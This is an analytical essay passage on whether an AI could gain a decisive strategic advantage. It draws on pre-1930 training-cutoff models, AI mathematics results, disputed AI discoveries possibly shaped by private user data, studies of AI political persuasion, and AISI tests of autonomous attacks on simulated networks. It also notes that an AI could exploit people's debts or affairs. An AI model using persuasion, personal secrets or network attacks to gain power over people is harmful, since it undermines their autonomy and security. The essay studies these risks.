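The cleanest test of what reasoning can derive from public knowledge would be to train a model only on text from before some date, then see whether it makes discoveries that people made later. Telling a current model to pretend the year is 1913 doesn't work reliably, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

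*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, one of the largest historical models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, including books, newspapers and patents. Its developers used older software to turn scanned pages into text because modern AI systems, though good at this task, sometimes insert recent facts into old documents.

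*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests another such model, TypewriterLM, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model knows about events after its cut-off date, modern text must have leaked into its training data. The paper also measures how well models predict descriptions of events, and historical models' predictions begin to worsen around the cut-off date. Neither check can catch every leak. For example, a model might answer a question about 1850 correctly because its training data included a modern account of 1850.

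So far, the evidence on these models is mostly about whether they know anything from after their cutoff dates. A model that doesn't could take the Einstein Test. By 1913, anyone could read Einstein's special theory of relativity, his early thoughts on gravity and acceleration, and measurements showing that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws. If a model worked out general relativity from these, it would show that reasoning can turn public information into knowledge no rival has.

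Failure would be much harder to interpret. Talkie trained on less than 2% as much text as Llama 3, and a model that small is a poor reasoner by current standards, so it might miss a discovery that a stronger model could have made from the same books. The result would also depend on which discovery was chosen. A brilliant model trained on text up to 1913 might have arrived at general relativity, but it couldn't have found Tutankhamun's tomb, because no publication gave its location and finding it required excavation.

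## AI systems in discovery, persuasion and computer security

Don Swanson worked out from 25 articles on fish oil and 34 on Raynaud's syndrome that fish oil might treat the syndrome. Nobody had published the idea before, and he called such ideas "undiscovered public knowledge". *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a later test by researchers at Albany Medical College, who gave fish oil to some of 32 patients and olive oil to the others. Swanson quoted their conclusion that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure".

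Swanson had no laboratory or secret information, and his reasoning took two easy steps. The hard part was having read both groups of articles, which makes this a very good example of the value of breadth. But his breadth gave him no lasting advantage. Once he published the idea, everyone else had it too, and doctors still needed a trial before they could rely on it.

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models hadn't made any discoveries like this. They had memorised a vast amount of what people have written, and Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice new connections. His question challenges the case for breadth, because the models had Swanson's advantage on a far larger scale. The lack of discoveries is probably partly because models often fail to combine two stored facts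 unless they write out the steps. Swanson was also looking for a connection, whereas most people were asking models for essays and code.

### Old answers and new proofs

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post.

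This was embarrassing as a claim about reasoning, but the model had still found answers missing from the main catalogue of the problems, which is a real use of broad knowledge and search. The task was easier than Swanson's, since GPT-5 only had to match a question with an existing answer.

AI systems have since produced answers that weren't in print. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July 2026 they had made significant contributions to mathematics on their own. Its example is Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom rated ten later results from GPT-6 Astra even more highly, though nobody had peer-reviewed them when SiliconANGLE reported on them in August.

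Companies rarely disclose how often their systems fail, so it is hard to judge the systems from announcements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that also counts failures. Bloom chose 68 problems, unsolved as of August 2026, that he considered important and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

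In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models had the same offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, far more than any mathematician could read, and no web access. Four of them solved nothing, while the fifth, Astra, solved two problems. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because across all of Epoch AI's runs Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. Astra may also remember more mathematics than the other models, so this isn't a pure comparison of reasoning, but it does show that access to a huge library isn't enough to solve these problems.

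In further attempts with larger budgets and different software, Astra solved only three more of the problems, while 172 attempts on the rest all failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the original run.

The requirement to use Lean probably lowered the scores. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on an earlier result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. Progress has been fast. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

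Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for an AI working from public information. Problems are fully stated, no opponent changes them, and a program can check the answers. Even a large lead in mathematics is far from a decisive strategic advantage, because a theorem gives no power until somebody finds a use for it. OpenAI also published its proofs, so its rivals can use them.

### Two disputed discoveries

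On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents, copies of Claude working on their own, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to two of the viruses' genes. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

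The agents needed to know about CRISPR to see the resemblance, but any biologist in the field knows about it too. The number of agents seems more important. If all 950 worked for the full 21 hours, they put in about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

It is less clear how much they discovered. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* in The Indian Express, the enzyme had appeared in earlier studies, and Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats and a second protein beside it. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists hadn't reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

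Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it (The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)). According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, using the same data Claude is supposed to have found for itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude hadn't been trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

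Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's denial, but Claude could well have made the discovery without Mestre's drafts. Mestre's own group had worked from the same data, and Amodei says that a team at Stanford University independently described a similar system. In either case, public knowledge didn't put Claude far ahead of everyone else. If Claude found the system unaided, it caught up with a university group that had been studying it for four years, and if it learned something from the drafts, it had help from unpublished information.

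A dispute about mathematics involves much more computing. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed. OpenAI says it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens of text. OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

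Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent about a year on a closely related problem with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was collaborating privately. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex as assistants. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, they obtained a blow-up result for a simpler set of equations on 15 August, about three weeks before OpenAI told Buckmaster of its own result. Buckmaster says OpenAI used the same idea he and Alpöge had quietly chosen, and that he knew of nobody else working on it.

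OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents looked at specific users' data to solve the problem. But it couldn't rule out that "de-identified" data, from which it has removed personal details, had helped improve its models (The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem*).

*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) explains that Buckmaster credits the basic approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the approach wasn't secret. But he and Alpöge had private knowledge of how far it could go. A hint of that could be valuable, just as knowing that a bomb could be built helped the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. Alpöge believed that OpenAI had heard rumours of a breakthrough, which could have reached the company without anybody opening a user's files.

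It is therefore impossible to say how much of the result came from public mathematics and how much from an enormous amount of reasoning, or whether private information contributed anything. But two people using commercially available AI assistants had come close enough to dispute the credit. OpenAI was probably weeks or months ahead of them, which is much less than a lead over every rival in every field that matters.

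### Facts as a means of persuasion

An AI acting in the world will often need people to cooperate. Patel thinks people cooperate mainly because of authority and trust, but an AI that was good enough at persuasion might gain their cooperation without much of either.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The study, also published in *Science*, covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

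Models instructed to give facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology, such as appealing to a person's moral values, were less persuasive than either. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the versions tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

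This is weaker evidence for the value of broad knowledge than it looks, because some of the claims were inaccurate. Overall, 81% of them were mostly accurate, but when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since a model instructed to make things up told more falsehoods without becoming more persuasive. The models needed a large supply of relevant claims, and it apparently didn't matter much whether those claims came from knowledge or were made up.

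Larger models, which generally store more facts, were somewhat more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training. A small Llama model became about as persuasive as the weaker of the two when a second program chose the most promising of at least twelve possible replies. Choosing replies well evidently made up for a lot of missing knowledge.

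Knowing more about the listener helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age and political party, which added 0.4 points on average. But anybody could get these facts from a questionnaire. Knowing about somebody's debts or affairs might be much more useful to an AI that was willing to exploit them.

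Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and research them in advance. They also held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the best persuaders, and hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The best performers could win up to £1,000. All the conversations were in writing.

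| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

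The AI normally wrote replies of almost 300 words in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The slowed-down AI still had all its knowledge but didn't beat well-prepared people, so breadth alone wasn't enough. Breadth did save it preparation. The debaters had spent about 16 paid hours researching ten issues, while the AI could have argued about hundreds of others just as readily. An organisation could use such an AI to replace many researchers and campaigners. However, the test doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning, because a short message has less room for both facts and arguments.

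In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. In follow-ups, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects on giving were no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

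A shift of 1.9 points might matter in a close election, especially if a campaign could repeat the conversations just before the vote, but it is far too small to make a population obey. The researchers also paid participants, and most voters won't volunteer for a long argument with a chatbot. It would count against Patel's view if people gave an AI lasting control of money or staff, but that is much harder to do than giving a few pence to a well-known charity.

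Opponents can also use persuasive AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if both sides have it, influence may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Their influence would come from controlling the models, and a rival model with as much knowledge could reduce it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Computer security seems to suit an AI with broad public knowledge, because people have published so much about how software works and fails. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which AI models attacked a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude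 Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the takeover in six out of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, involving industrial systems, in three out of ten, which no model had done before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three completed takeovers to six could be luck, but the overall trend isn't. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate was 4.7 months, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have progressed even faster than that.

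The institute attributes part of the gains to letting models work for longer. Models got further when it let them produce more text, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A model's weights don't change during an attempt, so its stored knowledge was the same at every token budget, and the improvement from larger budgets can't have come from broader knowledge.

The benefit of working for longer may not all have come from better reasoning. A model with more time can also explore more of the network and gain local knowledge that no training data contains. The simulations don't show how much of the benefit came from each. It is also unclear why Mythos Preview got further than Opus 4.6 on the same budget. Both were presumably trained on much the same public writing about computer security, so better reasoning or more practice at such tasks seems a more likely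 explanation than broader knowledge.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. The institute had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can take over at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but isn't sure whether the model could take over well-defended ones.

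A state has thousands of networks, and the most important ones are guarded, backed up and sometimes disconnected from the internet. Its defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses, and they have the advantage of knowing their own systems. But they may be slow to fix what they find, and an attacker needs only one weakness they missed. If one side had the best model to itself for several months, it could perhaps do enormous damage. Such damage would be closer to what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage than to a decisive one, because damaging a country's computers doesn't give the attacker control of its government, let alone of all its allies.

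### What users tell a deployed AI

AI systems receive a great deal of non-public information when people use them for work. Users paste in contracts, medical letters and half-finished research, and companies connect models to their email and stock records. Anthropic sells a research tool, Claude Science, that scientists can run on their own computers or on remote machines, and its agents connect to specialised scientific software. Such an assistant may receive the results of a failed experiment the same afternoon, although the scientists might never publish them.

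One copy of a model doesn't automatically have access to the information given to another. Suppose two bakeries use the same model to prepare their bids for a hotel's bread contract. The two copies have identical weights, but each has only its own bakery's price in the text it is working from. When a conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless software has saved it.

Whoever holds the records of both conversations could know both bids. A developer could train its next model on such records or put them in a shared store for every copy to search. Training would be slow, since the new model might not come out for months, and unreliable, since models often fail to retain or recall a fact that appears only once or twice in their training data. Training is therefore a poor way to learn one bakery's price, but the new model might learn a promising method that many users have discussed.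 A shared store would give any copy the exact price within seconds.

In the disputes about discoveries, OpenAI can truthfully deny that its agents looked up Buckmaster's conversations even if it doesn't know whether his ideas, or similar ones, affected its models through training. The mathematician Andreas Thom has asked whether his private chats with ChatGPT contributed to an earlier OpenAI result. An OpenAI researcher told him they hadn't, but Thom said the answer didn't settle whether the company had trained on his chats.

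Some arrangements make pooling much harder. Anthropic offers business customers a system that stores their data in cloud infrastructure they control. A government can go further and run a model on isolated computers, so its war plans never reach the developer.

A developer that pooled everything its users told it would come closer to Hayek's fully informed planner than any government ministry has. It might know what thousands of competing firms intended to charge, which experiments had failed and which officials were unhappy in their jobs. No other source of information discussed here could give an AI such a broad advantage over its opponents. But the advantage would come from secret and local knowledge, which an AI that had only read published work would lack.

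Even this would fall well short of a decisive advantage. The records would leave out whatever people didn't type or connect, and much of the rest would soon be out of date. The supply of records also depends on customers, who can share their secrets with another company instead. After Anthropic's announcement, Mestre said he was winding down his projects with Claude and switching to other companies' models.
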